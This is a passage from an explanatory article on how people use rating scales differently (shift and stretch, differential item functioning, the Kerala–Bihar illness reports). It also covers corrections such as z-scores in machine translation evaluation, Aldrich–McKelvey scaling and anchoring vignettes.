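# Differences in how people use rating scales, and how anchoring vignettes and other methods correct for them

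## What a rating reports, and how raters can differ

A rating scale is a set of ordered answers, in words or numbers, that people use to judge something, such as their own health, a teacher, a film or a chatbot's reply. Researchers rely on these scales because no instrument can measure many of the things they study, such as pain or contentment. But people use the scales differently. Two patients with equally bad backs may tick "moderate" and "severe", and anyone comparing their forms will conclude that one back is worse than the other.

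Most scales have one of two formats. On a Likert-type scale, the respondent picks one of a few labelled categories. For example, King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, with five answers from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". On a numeric scale, the respondent gives a number. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, had people move a slider between 0 and 100. They point out that most research on self-reported well-being assumes everybody uses the scale in the same way. The assumption is false if one person answers 70 where another would answer 80 for the same level of well-being. They call such differences scale-use heterogeneity.

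### From a state to a number

The latent level is the unobserved quantity that a rating should convey, such as how satisfied someone really is. The reporting function, a term from the economist Andrew Oswald, is the rule by which that person turns the level into an answer. In the account of a happiness survey in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function* (Oswald, 2008), people look inside themselves, settle on how happy they are (*h*), and then decide where on the scale to put their mark, *r*(*h*). The account requires only that happier people give higher answers.

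Suppose the average rater's number equals the latent level. Ana adds 10, so *r*(*h*) = *h* + 10. Ben keeps to the middle of the scale, with *r*(*h*) = 25 + 0.5*h*.

| Latent level | Average rater | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 70 |

When both have a satisfaction level of 70, Ana reports 80 and Ben reports 60. A report of 60 means a level of 50 if it comes from Ana and 70 if it comes from Ben. If Ana is at 70 and Ben is at 90, Ana gives the higher number even though she is less satisfied. At 30 they give the same number, so a researcher who compared them only at that level would not notice that they use the scale differently.

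Ana's ratings are shifted a fixed distance above the average rater's for the same states. Ben's are stretched by a factor of one half, so an improvement of 20 points in his life raises his rating by only 10. A person can have both a shift and a stretch, and the general form is *r*(*h*) = *a* + *bh*, where *a* and *b* depend on the person. Benjamin and colleagues describe each respondent by two such numbers, a "shifter" and a "stretcher".

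On a scale with categories, the reporting function rises in steps. The steps occur at thresholds, the latent levels at which a person moves from one category to the next. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, illustrates this with three groups rating their health from "poor" to "excellent". The first group sets its thresholds high, the second sets them lower, and the third sets them close together, so the same state of health is "good" in the first group, "very good" in the second and "excellent" in the third. Moving all the thresholds by the same amount produces a shift, and moving them closer together produces a stretch. But a person who hardly ever calls their health "poor", and otherwise answers like everyone else, has only one threshold out of place, and adding or multiplying can't correct that.

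A reporting function can also curve. Oswald's concern was a finding from happiness research: reported happiness rises with income, but by less and less as income grows. Many had taken this as proof that each extra pound buys less happiness than the last. If *y* is income, reported happiness is *R*(*y*) = *r*(*h*(*y*)), and its slope is

*R*′(*y*) = *r*′(*h*) · *h*′(*y*).

Since *r*′ is positive, reported and actual happiness must rise and fall together, and the direction of an effect is safe. The curvature is another matter:

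*R*″(*y*) = *r*″(*h*) · *h*′(*y*)² + *r*′(*h*) · *h*″(*y*).

The first term reflects the bend in how people use the scale and the second reflects the bend in happiness itself, but the survey measures only their sum. For example, every extra unit of income might add the same amount of happiness, while people grow reluctant to go higher as they near the top of the scale and report ten times the square root of their level. Reports of 50, 60, 70 and 80 would then stand for levels of 25, 36, 49 and 64. Each further ten points would take a bigger improvement than the last, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that income has diminishing returns. Oswald notes that a finer scale would not fix this, because the illusion would persist even if people could answer with any number they liked.

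To see a reporting function directly, one needs both the true level and the report. Oswald collected both for height by asking 219 students at Warwick University to mark on a line, from "very short" to "very tall", how tall they felt relative to their own gender, and then having them measured. Across the whole sample, the relationship between marks and height curved very slightly. Within each sex, he could not reject a straight line, and the correlation was about 0.8. But each student made only one mark, so the straight line describes the group, and individual students may have followed quite different rules. People also compare heights every day, which they can hardly do with happiness, and Oswald leaves open whether the result carries over.

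### Order, equal steps and comparability

How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to do with the numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts that the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed and still represent the same facts. He argued that researchers should use only statistics whose conclusions hold after those changes.

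On an ordinal scale, only the order of the categories has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. But relabelling can change which group has the higher average. Suppose three people in one group all answer 3 on a five-point scale, and three in another answer 2, 2 and 4. The first group has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. If the top two categories are relabelled from 4 and 5 to 6 and 7, the second group's average rises to 3.33 and the first group's stays at 3. The first group has the higher median under both labellings.

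On an interval scale, equal numerical steps represent equal differences in the latent level. The scale can be changed only by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and such changes never reverse a comparison of averages. A person's ratings form an interval scale exactly when their reporting function is a straight line. Oswald calls this linearity a form of cardinality and, from a theorist's point of view, expects it only in restrictive cases.

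Whether ratings are comparable between people is separate from whether each person's scale has equal steps. Ana and Ben both have straight-line reporting functions, so each has an interval scale, but their numbers can't be compared directly, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can't be compared without their units. Conversely, if everyone's reporting function had the same curve, a higher number would always mean a higher level, whoever gave it, but the steps would still be unequal. Ratings can also be partly comparable. Ana differs from the average rater only by a shift, so her level can't be compared with the average rater's, but her *changes* can, because ten points more means the same for both.

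### Differential item functioning

Survey researchers call such differences differential item functioning, or DIF, a term from educational testing, where an item is a test question. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, finds the idea as early as 1950, when Paul Lazarsfeld wrote of "biased questions". In 1973 Angoff and Ford plotted how hard questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, were for Black students against how hard they were for White students, and treated questions far from the general trend as suspect. Frederic Lord made the idea more precise in 1977. For each question, one can plot the chance of a right answer against ability. If two groups have different curves, the question is biased, and if the bias is substantial, the question should come out of the test. On a first pass, Lord found significant differences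 in 46 of 85 SAT questions.

Thissen's worked example is a spelling test that 1,000 college students took. Among students of equal spelling ability, the men did better on "grenade" and "shrapnel" and the women on "velveteen" and "opal".

Differential item functioning (DIF) was earlier called "item bias", and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, still used both terms. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, attributes the change to the highly politicized debate over test scores and race. The new term was more palatable and also more careful, since it describes a statistical pattern, people from one group answering correctly more often than equally knowledgeable people from another, and leaves open whether the question is at fault. Zumbo also separates uniform DIF, which resembles shift because one group's curve is simply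 displaced, from nonuniform DIF, which resembles stretch because the gap depends on ability and the curves may cross.

A question about someone's own life has no right answer, so in surveys differential item functioning (DIF) means that people at the same latent level answer the same question in systematically different ways. King and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the question about say in government, respondents may agree on what "say" means but disagree on how much of it counts as "a lot", which is DIF in the response categories. Or one respondent may think of elections and another of personal connections, in which case they are rating different things and the DIF is in the question itself. Grol-Prokopczyk gives an example from health. People in a poor country may see obesity as a sign that someone has escaped hunger, while people in a rich one may see it as a risk of diabetes. Shown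 the same obese person, they perceive different levels of health before they choose a category.

The two are easy to confuse. Oswald's male students rated their height at 6.00 on average and the women rated theirs at 4.93, although he had asked them all to compare themselves with their own sex. Men may place their marks higher for the same relative height, some of them may have ignored the instruction and compared themselves with everybody, or the men who took part may have been tall for men. King and colleagues' correction has respondents also rate short descriptions of hypothetical people. It is designed for DIF in the categories and assumes there is none in the question.

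### Kerala and Bihar

The best-known case comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in 2002 about self-reported illness in India. Kerala has the highest literacy and longest life expectancy of any Indian state, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has low life expectancy and very poor medical services, yet it is among the states that report the least illness. Disease by disease, Americans report more illness than Keralites. Judged by these reports, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the sickest. Grol-Prokopczyk cites a similar result from a comparison of self-rated health in 46 countries, in which Indonesia, Nepal and Peru ranked among the five healthiest and Spain and France among the bottom five.

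The gap in reported illness between Kerala and Bihar has since grown. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (Bramhankar, Dhar and Sharma, 2024) used national surveys of illness in the previous fifteen days. Kerala's rate rose from 112 per thousand people in 1995 to 294 in 2018. The paper's figures for Bihar's four groups of disease add up to about 38 per thousand in 1995 and 25 in 2018. Kerala's rate was therefore about three times Bihar's in 1995 and nearly twelve times Bihar's in 2018.

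Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and decent clinics are better able to recognise their own illnesses, while people without them take treatable conditions for natural states of being. The wording of the surveys means such differences can affect the answers. According to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), the national surveys of the 1950s identified illness by visible signs, such as being unable to carry on normal activities. By 2014 they counted any deviation from physical or mental well-being, and each household had to decide what that was.

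Some of the gap is surely real, though. In 2018 Indians aged 60 and over reported illness at a rate of 304 per thousand, against 43 among those aged 15 to 44, and a state where people live longer has more old people. Different thresholds don't explain all of the rest, either. Noncommunicable diseases made up 177 of Kerala's 294 per thousand and only about 3 of Bihar's 25. Diabetes and high blood pressure often go unnoticed until somebody tests for them, so a man in Bihar who has never been tested may fail to report them because he doesn't know he has them, not because he has a stricter standard for the word "ill".

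If Sen is right that disadvantage hides illness, poorer and less educated people should report less of it. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this on Indian surveys in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* As Srinivasan and colleagues summarise the results, they found instead that people with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting an illness. Srinivasan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with data from 2014. The raw rates that Bramhankar and colleagues give for 2018 are more mixed. Illiterate people reported more illness than graduates (107 against 70 per thousand), but the richest households reported far more than the poorest (126 against 52), and neither comparison allows for age. Even a clear gradient by education would not refute Sen, because if less educated people are much sicker,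 they can report more illness than others and still leave much of it out. The gradient is evidence that self-reports partly reflect differences in health among individuals within India, but it does little to show that the ranking of the states is reliable.

### The identification problem

Each rating depends on both the respondent's actual level of what is being rated and how they use the scale, but the researcher sees only the rating. Longer questionnaires in Kerala and Bihar would therefore not settle the dispute, even with careful answers and large samples.

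Take the simple case in which person *i* has a shift and a stretch, and rates *J* situations from their own life. The reports are

*R*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*h*ᵢⱼ.

That gives *J* numbers for *J* + 2 unknowns. For any number *c* and any positive number *d*, the reports stay the same if every level *h*ᵢⱼ becomes *c* + *dh*ᵢⱼ, *b*ᵢ becomes *b*ᵢ/*d*, and *a*ᵢ becomes *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*c*/*d*. Someone who answers 50, 55 and 60 in three successive years may be at those levels. With Ana's rule the levels would be 40, 45 and 50, and with Ben's they would be 50, 60 and 70, which is twice the improvement. A fourth year adds one report and one unknown level, so there are still two more unknowns than reports. If reporting functions may also curve, even more combinations fit.

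An assumption can decide between the possible explanations, but the result then depends on that assumption. For example, setting everyone's average rating to the same value removes the shift, but Benjamin and colleagues object that such methods also remove real differences between people. Grol-Prokopczyk similarly writes that survey researchers can observe neither the thresholds nor the perceived levels, and typically have to assume one to estimate the other.

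Testing has the same gap. To say that a question is unusually hard for one group, an analyst must first know how able the groups are, and estimates that from an "anchor", a set of questions presumed free of DIF. Thissen reports a study that used the average of nine diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder as the anchor and found DIF between adolescents and adults in all nine. Adults more often got higher ratings on four criteria, and adolescents on the other five. If all nine had raised the same group's ratings by the same amount, the analysis would have found no DIF, only a difference in how disordered the two groups were.

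It does help to know the levels from a source other than the ratings, as Oswald did from measurements of each student's height. Without such a source, it is enough to have people rate things whose level is the same for everyone, so that *h*ᵢⱼ becomes *h*ⱼ. *N* people rating *J* things then give *N* × *J* reports, but the only unknowns are *J* levels and two constants per person. With a few things to rate, the reports soon outnumber the unknowns. The reports still don't fix the zero point or the unit of the common scale, so Ana's shift and Ben's stretch can be worked out only relative to other raters.

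## Corrections that use only the ratings themselves

Most surveys contain no shared items, so researchers often try to remove differences in scale use by arithmetic on the answers they already have. The simplest method is centring, which subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. In the notation of the last section, if *R̄*ᵢ is person *i*'s average rating and *h̄*ᵢ their average latent level, then

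*R*ᵢⱼ − *R̄*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ(*h*ᵢⱼ − *h̄*ᵢ).

The shift *a*ᵢ drops out, but so does the person's general level of well-being.

Suppose Carla and Dev rate their health, work and friendships, and both use the scale exactly as the average rater does. Carla's life is going well and Dev's is going badly.

| | Health | Work | Friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's ratings | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Dev's ratings | 30 | 35 | 40 |
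| Either person, centred | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Either person, standardised | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Centring makes them identical, which removes a real difference of 50 points even though there was no difference in scale use to correct.

Standardising goes one step further and divides by *s*ᵢ, the standard deviation of the person's own ratings:

*z*ᵢⱼ = (*R*ᵢⱼ − *R̄*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ.

The result is a z-score. If the reporting function is a straight line, this removes the stretch as well as the shift, because *s*ᵢ is *b*ᵢ times the standard deviation of the person's latent levels. But it also removes real differences in how uneven people's lives are. Someone at 20, 50 and 80 gets the same −1, 0 and 1 as Carla, whose best and worst areas are only ten points apart.

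Centring does suit questions about differences within a person. Carla and Dev are both happier with their friendships than with their health, and the centred scores preserve that. It is much less suitable for studying how answers to different questions correlate. Raw ratings exaggerate those correlations. If shifts vary as much between people as latent levels do, two unrelated questions will have a correlation of 0.5, because generous raters score high on both. Centring overcorrects, since each person's centred scores must add up to zero and a high score on one question forces lower ones elsewhere. With three questions that have equal variances and equal correlations, the centred scores correlate at −0.5, whatever the original correlation was.

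### Fixed effects

In panel data, where researchers survey the same people repeatedly, the usual form of centring is a regression with individual fixed effects. It gives each person their own constant:

*R*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *βx*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ,

where *t* is the date, *x* might be whether the person is unemployed, and *ε* is random error. Estimating *β* this way is equivalent to centring each person's ratings and circumstances over time. The analyst compares Dev in work with Dev out of work, and never compares Dev with Carla, so it does no harm that their averages disappear. The price is that fixed effects give no answer about anything that stays constant. They could not rank Kerala against Bihar, because hardly anyone in the survey moves from one to the other.

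As Benjamin and colleagues point out, fixed effects adjust for average differences in scale use but not for differences in stretch or changes in scale use over time. Suppose losing a job lowers everyone's satisfaction by 20 points. An average rater's answer falls by 20, but the answer of someone who uses the scale like Ben in the last section falls by only 10. If Ben's way of answering is common in one country and rare in another, an analyst will conclude that unemployment hurts less in the first. And if people who lose their jobs gradually lower their standards, their ratings will recover even if their satisfaction doesn't.

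Both problems seem to be large in practice. Benjamin and colleagues used questions with the same true answer for everyone and estimated that only about half of the variance in people's shifts persisted over a median gap of seven weeks, compared with nearly 90% of the variance in their stretches. Fixed effects remove only the part of a shift that persists, and they don't remove stretch at all.

### When standardising is sound

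Standardising works much better when the raters are all judging the same things. Then *h*ᵢⱼ becomes *h*ⱼ, and the average and standard deviation of the latent levels, *h̄* and *s*ₕ, are the same for every rater. Apart from random error,

*z*ᵢⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *h̄*) / *s*ₕ,

which contains nothing about rater *i*. A low average can now only mean a harsh rater.

Centring also works if raters judge random draws from the same pool, provided each rater judges enough items. If the quality of the items has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average quality of 25 random items will typically differ from the pool's average by 4 points, and that of 100 items by 2. Centring removes the error from a rater's shift but adds this sampling error, so with 25 items per rater, it is worth doing if raters' shifts have a standard deviation of more than roughly 4 points.

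The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which people score the output of competing systems. In 2016–18, according to *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), the organisers standardised scores by each assessor's own mean and standard deviation to account for differences in scoring strategy. They then ranked the systems by their average z-scores. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the 2020 contest published both raw scores and z-scores. Assessors generally rated only some of each system's documents, and different ones for different systems, so the z-scores depended on how evenly the work was divided among assessors.

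Annotators may get an uneven mix of items even when a computer assigns the items at random. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, their paper on the annotation tool of that name, warn that a pessimistic annotator can happen to see one system more often than others. That system's raw scores are then unfairly low, and z-scores help. But an annotator who happens to see mostly bad translations will also have a low average, and in that case z-scores make the bad systems look better than they are.

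Choosing between raw scores and z-scores can change which system ranks first. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), the two gave similar rankings when workers judged text alone, but the rankings differed more in a multimodal version of the task, where PROMT came first on z-scores and Lan-Bridge on raw scores. According to the paper, a human translation should ideally have come first, so neither ranking seems a safe standard for judging the other.

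*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) still standardised scores from expert annotators, but the contest has moved toward having annotators judge the same material. In 2025 its organisers ranked systems by plain averages and gave all annotators working on the same language an identical control task to measure their individual biases. WMT (2026) listed "contrastive" human evaluation among the year's largest changes. Annotators see three systems' translations at the same time, mark the errors and score each translation from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026). An annotator's shift cancels out of the differences between those three scores, whatever else that person has rated, but the stretch remains.

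The 2026 plans also included "dynamic sampling" of what annotators see. Pearmut offers a form that samples more often from the systems currently in the lead, which identifies the best ones sooner. As a result, annotators who start late tend to see better translations. Standardising by annotator would then remove part of the leading systems' real advantage, because the late annotators' high averages would partly reflect better translations.

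### Modelling the whole questionnaire

Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed a more sophisticated correction for customer surveys, where people typically answer many questions on a scale with a few categories. Instead of computing each person's mean and standard deviation separately, their model estimates everyone's scale use together. Person *i* has a latent response to question *j*,

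*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *τ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ*ⱼ is the average response to the question, *τ*ᵢ is the person's shift, *σ*ᵢ is their stretch, and *z*ᵢⱼ is their own opinion relative to the average. The opinions follow a normal distribution, with a matrix Σ that describes how they vary and how they correlate across questions.

In the model, a person chooses category *d* if their latent response *y*ᵢⱼ lies between the thresholds *c*_{*d*−1} and *c*_{*d*}. In bayesm's *MCMC Algorithm for Multivariate Ordinal Data with Scale Usage Heterogeneity*, the manual page for software that fits the model, the thresholds follow a curve, *c*_{*d*} = *k*₀ + *k*₁*d* + *k*₂*d*². The categories can therefore be wider at one end of the scale than at the other, but the curve is the same for everyone.

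The model is hierarchical because the individual values of *τ*ᵢ and ln *σ*ᵢ come from a common normal distribution, which the model estimates along with them. As a result, the less a person's answers reveal about their scale use, the closer their estimates stay to the group average, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage can't make up for a very short questionnaire, though, and the manual tells users not to attempt the method with only a few questions.

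The data were 1,811 responses to a survey about advertising in the Yellow Pages, a business telephone directory. According to bayesm's *Customer Satisfaction Data*, the survey had ten questions, such as satisfaction with pricing and reach, on a ten-point scale. Rossi and colleagues found that after adjustment, the correlations between the questions were very different and the ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. This closer link with purchases is the best evidence for the method, because purchases are measured separately from the ratings. If the model had mostly removed real satisfaction, the link would probably have weakened. Still, the survey covered only one product, and buying depends on much besides satisfaction.

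The difficulty with Carla and Dev also remains. A customer who gives high marks on all ten questions may be a generous rater, with a high *τ*ᵢ, or may really like everything about the product, which the model can express through positive correlations in Σ. If everyone had the same stretch, we could estimate only the sum of the two effects from the answers. Differences in stretch help a little to separate them, but much of the separation comes from assumptions about the distributions.

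Another limitation of the model, according to Muthukumarana and Swartz in *Bayesian Analysis of Ordinal Survey Data using the Dirichlet Process*, is that it can't adequately describe someone who answers mostly with 2s and 4s on a five-point scale. In their alternative, each person has a stretch that moves their answers toward or away from the midpoint, and the model groups people with similar habits. They applied it to 75 students' answers to 15 questions about a statistics course. It found about ten groups on average, but any number from 3 to 18 was roughly equally likely, so the data gave little indication of how many types of rater there were. One student gave the top mark on all 15 questions, which could mean that the student loved the course or ticked the last box every time.

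### Response styles and control items

Psychologists and market researchers have studied the same habits under the name "response styles". Acquiescence is a tendency to give high ratings or to agree with a statement however it is worded, and disacquiescence is the opposite. Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a tendency to choose the middle. Acquiescence and disacquiescence correspond roughly to shift, and extreme and midpoint responding to stretch.

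The simplest measures are counts, such as how often a person chooses an endpoint. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) mentions this count and the standard deviation of the person's answers. If researchers calculate these measures from the questions they want to correct, they can mistake real differences for a habit of using the scale, as with standardising. For example, a patient who reports no pain in one knee and the worst possible pain in the other may be right.

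One remedy is to measure style on separate control items, such as questions drawn at random from many different psychological questionnaires. Presumably nobody has a high true level on all of them, so someone who gives high answers throughout probably has a high shift. Suppose that person *i*'s average control answer is *a*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ and their life-satisfaction rating is *a*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is their shift, *c*ᵢ is their true average level on the control items, and *h*ᵢ is their true life satisfaction. Subtracting the control average from the rating removes the shift and leaves *h*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ. The correction works only if *c*ᵢ is unrelated to *h*ᵢ, meaning that among people with the same scale use, answers to the control items must be independent of answers to the question of interest.

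For a narrow question, such as how much someone likes a brand of soap, that may be nearly true. Benjamin and colleagues argue that it will rarely be true for life satisfaction, which probably correlates with most of what psychological and economic questions measure. If satisfied people really have more energy and more friends, and the control items ask about both, the correction will subtract part of their satisfaction.

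Even so, such adjustments can show which findings are sensitive to response style. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study by Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2019) of how well-being changes with age. Controlling for response style altered the age patterns for pain and fatigue but had relatively little effect on those for life satisfaction and health. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez that used a marker from outside the survey, the grade pupils need to pass at school. Countries' pass marks were related to their average reported well-being, presumably because both reflect local habits in using numbers. This is suggestive, but countries with different pass marks also differ in many other ways.

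### Political candidates as shared anchors

Election surveys often contain better material. They may ask voters to place both themselves and the candidates on a left-right scale, which lets researchers use the candidates as shared items. The political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey proposed this in *A Method of Scaling* (1977) and applied it to the American presidential elections of 1968 and 1972.

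In their model, candidate *j* has a true position *h*ⱼ. Voter *i* perceives it with a random error *u*ᵢⱼ that averages zero, and then distorts it in a straight line when answering:

*R*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ(*h*ⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ).

The method uses least squares to find the candidates' positions and each voter's two constants. A convention fixes the zero and unit of the common scale. Removing the distortion from a voter's self-placement then gives the voter's position on that scale.

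For example, suppose three candidates stand at 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Priya places them correctly and puts herself at 4. Tom places them at 4, 5 and 6 and puts himself at 4. Tom's answers fit *R* = 3 + 0.5*h*, so his own position is (4 − 3)/0.5 = 2. Although both rated themselves 4, Priya is a centrist and Tom shares the leftmost candidate's position. This assumes that Tom uses the scale the same way for himself as for the candidates.

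The method needs at least three candidates. With only one or two there is no unique solution, because a straight line can be drawn exactly through any two points (Swatton, *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*). It also needs a survey that asks for both kinds of placement, which makes it a rather niche technique (Swatton 2022, *Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling*).

Some voters who know little about politics put the candidates in roughly the reverse order. They end up with a negative stretch, so the correction moves a self-described left-winger to the right. The *aldmck* function in the software by Poole, Rosenthal and colleagues counts voters with negative weights separately. King and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Palfrey and Poole that the method recovers candidates' positions well, even when some candidates are harder to place than others, but pulls voters' positions toward the average,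 especially those of poorly informed voters.

King and colleagues nevertheless considered political scientists' models of this kind the most satisfactory corrections for differential item functioning in any field. They describe a similar method, by Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), for the scores that interest groups give American legislators. It uses the same legislator's scores at different times as the anchor, assuming that the legislator's expected score stays constant.

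Their main reservation is that politicians have reasons to appear different to different voters, which makes them bad anchors. A candidate who manages to be "all things to all people" will look left-wing to some voters and right-wing to others, and the model will wrongly treat some of this difference in perception as a difference in how voters use the scale. Surveys of health and happiness lack even these imperfect anchors, because there is no one whom all the respondents know and could rate.

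## Anchoring vignettes and the models that use them

When there is no real person whom all the respondents know, researchers can ask them to rate hypothetical people instead. King and colleagues, from Harvard University and the World Health Organization (WHO), had people rate themselves and then rate several hypothetical people on the same scale, after reading or hearing a few sentences about each. They called these descriptions anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same hypothetical people, so if two groups give them different ratings, it is probably because the groups use the scale differently. The vignettes serve the same purpose as the candidates in Aldrich and McKelvey's method, but researchers can write them for almost any topic. Vignettes also avoid the problem that politicians can benefit from appearing different to different respondents.

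### Five people without clean water

Their main example is the question about say in government. All five people in the vignettes lack clean drinking water, but they differ in what they can do about it. From the most say to the least, they are:

1. Alison, who with her neighbours supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems set to win.
2. Imelda, who is collecting signatures with her neighbours for a petition that they will present to each party before the election.
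3. Jane, who lacks water because of the government's industrial plans. An opposition party promises to help, but she thinks it futile to vote for it because the government is certain to win.
4. Toshiro, whose local leaders could solve the problem but have said that industrial development matters more.
5. Moses, who can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

After each description, the interviewer asks how much say that person has, using the same wording and five possible answers as in the question about the respondent's own say. The corrected results therefore measure only the kind of say that the vignettes describe, which here is mostly influence through elections. A researcher studying influence through personal connections, such as a cousin in a ministry, would need different vignettes.

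Respondents should think of the person in a vignette as someone like themselves in every other way, so King and colleagues changed the names to suit each respondent's sex and culture where they could. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to common questions about the method, advises against asking respondents to imagine themselves in the situation. When people had to imagine suffering some misfortune themselves, their answers were more extreme than expected, and fewer of them answered.

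King and colleagues recommended asking respondents to rate themselves first and then presenting the vignettes in random order because, according to the guide, the vignettes would otherwise influence the self-ratings. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* argues, based on experiments in a telephone survey and an online survey, that reading the vignettes first can help people understand the question. The same experiments tested a shortcut in which respondents compare themselves directly with a vignette in a single question, and the answers were less consistent and less informative. King and colleagues had earlier tried asking people to choose the vignette closest to their own level, which also worked less well, partly because people had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind.

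### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

The correction rests on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the answer categories for a question in the same way when rating themselves as when rating the people in the vignettes. Ana, who adds 10 points to everything, satisfies it if she adds 10 points for Alison too. She may use the scale differently for another question, but that question then needs its own vignettes. Response consistency would fail if people who feel inferior to the person in a vignette applied a stricter standard to themselves when choosing "a lot of say".

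Vignette equivalence means that all respondents perceive the level in any vignette in the same way and on the same one-dimensional scale, apart from random error. People may misjudge Jane's situation, but one group must not systematically think she has more say than another group does. King and colleagues found an example of how equivalence can fail when they considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. In interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

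The guide explains the correction as a subtraction. A person's self-rating contains their latent level plus a distortion *D*ₛ, and their ratings of the vignettes reveal a distortion *D*ᵥ. Subtracting *D*ᵥ from the self-rating leaves the latent level plus *D*ₛ − *D*ᵥ. Under response consistency the two distortions are equal, so only the latent level remains. When they differ, the correction still helps if *D*ₛ − *D*ᵥ is closer to zero than *D*ₛ. If Ana adds 10 points to her self-rating and 4 to her vignette ratings, the error falls from 10 to 6. If she adds 10 to her self-rating and takes 5 off her vignette ratings, the error grows to 15. According to the guide, the first kind of case should be much more common, since the same person with the same habits gives both ratings. The next section covers how well the evidence supports this.

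### Correcting one person's answer

The arithmetic is easiest when people answer with numbers, make no random errors and have straight-line reporting functions. King and colleagues use this case to explain the idea behind their full model. Let *μ*ᵢ be person *i*'s own latent level, and let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the levels in two vignettes. The person's three answers are

*y*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ

*z*ᵢ₁ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*θ*₁

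*z*ᵢ₂ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*θ*₂.

Response consistency puts the same *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ in all three lines. Vignette equivalence means that *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ don't depend on who is answering. Since the zero point and unit of the latent scale are arbitrary, we can set *θ*₁ = 0 and *θ*₂ = 1. Then *z*ᵢ₁ = *a*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ₂ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, so the gap between the two vignette ratings is *b*ᵢ. Putting both into the first line gives

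*μ*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ₁) / (*z*ᵢ₂ − *z*ᵢ₁).

The result is the person's position relative to the two vignettes. It is 0 for someone level with the lower vignette and 1 for someone level with the higher one, and can fall outside that range.

| | Own rating | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 8 | (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.5 |
| Omar | 5 | 2 | 6 | (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75 |
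| Sofia | 6.5 | 5 | 7 | (6.5 − 5)/(7 − 5) = 0.75 |

Omar rates himself lower than Lena rates herself, but his level is higher. They have the same stretch, since both put the vignettes four points apart, but Omar rates any given level two points lower than Lena does. Sofia has the same level as Omar but differs from him in both shift and stretch.

The formula is sensitive to mistakes. If Lena carelessly rates the lower vignette 5 instead of 4, her corrected level falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the vignettes were so similar that she would normally rate them 4 and 5, the same mistake would make the two ratings equal, and the formula would divide by zero.

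### Recoding answers against the vignettes

Most surveys offer a few categories, and nobody knows whether the steps between them are equal. King and colleagues' simplest method uses only the order of the answers. It replaces each person's own rating with its position among that person's vignette ratings. With *J* vignettes that the respondent rates in ascending order, there are 2*J* + 1 possible positions:

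- *C*ᵢ = 1 if *y*ᵢ < *z*ᵢ₁
- *C*ᵢ = 2 if *y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ₁
- *C*ᵢ = 3 if *z*ᵢ₁ < *y*ᵢ < *z*ᵢ₂
- and so on, up to *C*ᵢ = 2*J* + 1 if *y*ᵢ > *z*ᵢ*J*.

Suppose a woman and a man both answer "some say", the third of five options, about themselves, and also rate Moses, Jane and Alison on the same scale. The woman rates Moses 2, Jane 4 and Alison 5. Her own 3 lies between Moses and Jane, so her code is 3. The man rates them 1, 2 and 4, so his own 3 lies between Jane and Alison and his code is 5. The recoding places him higher than her even though they gave themselves the same rating.

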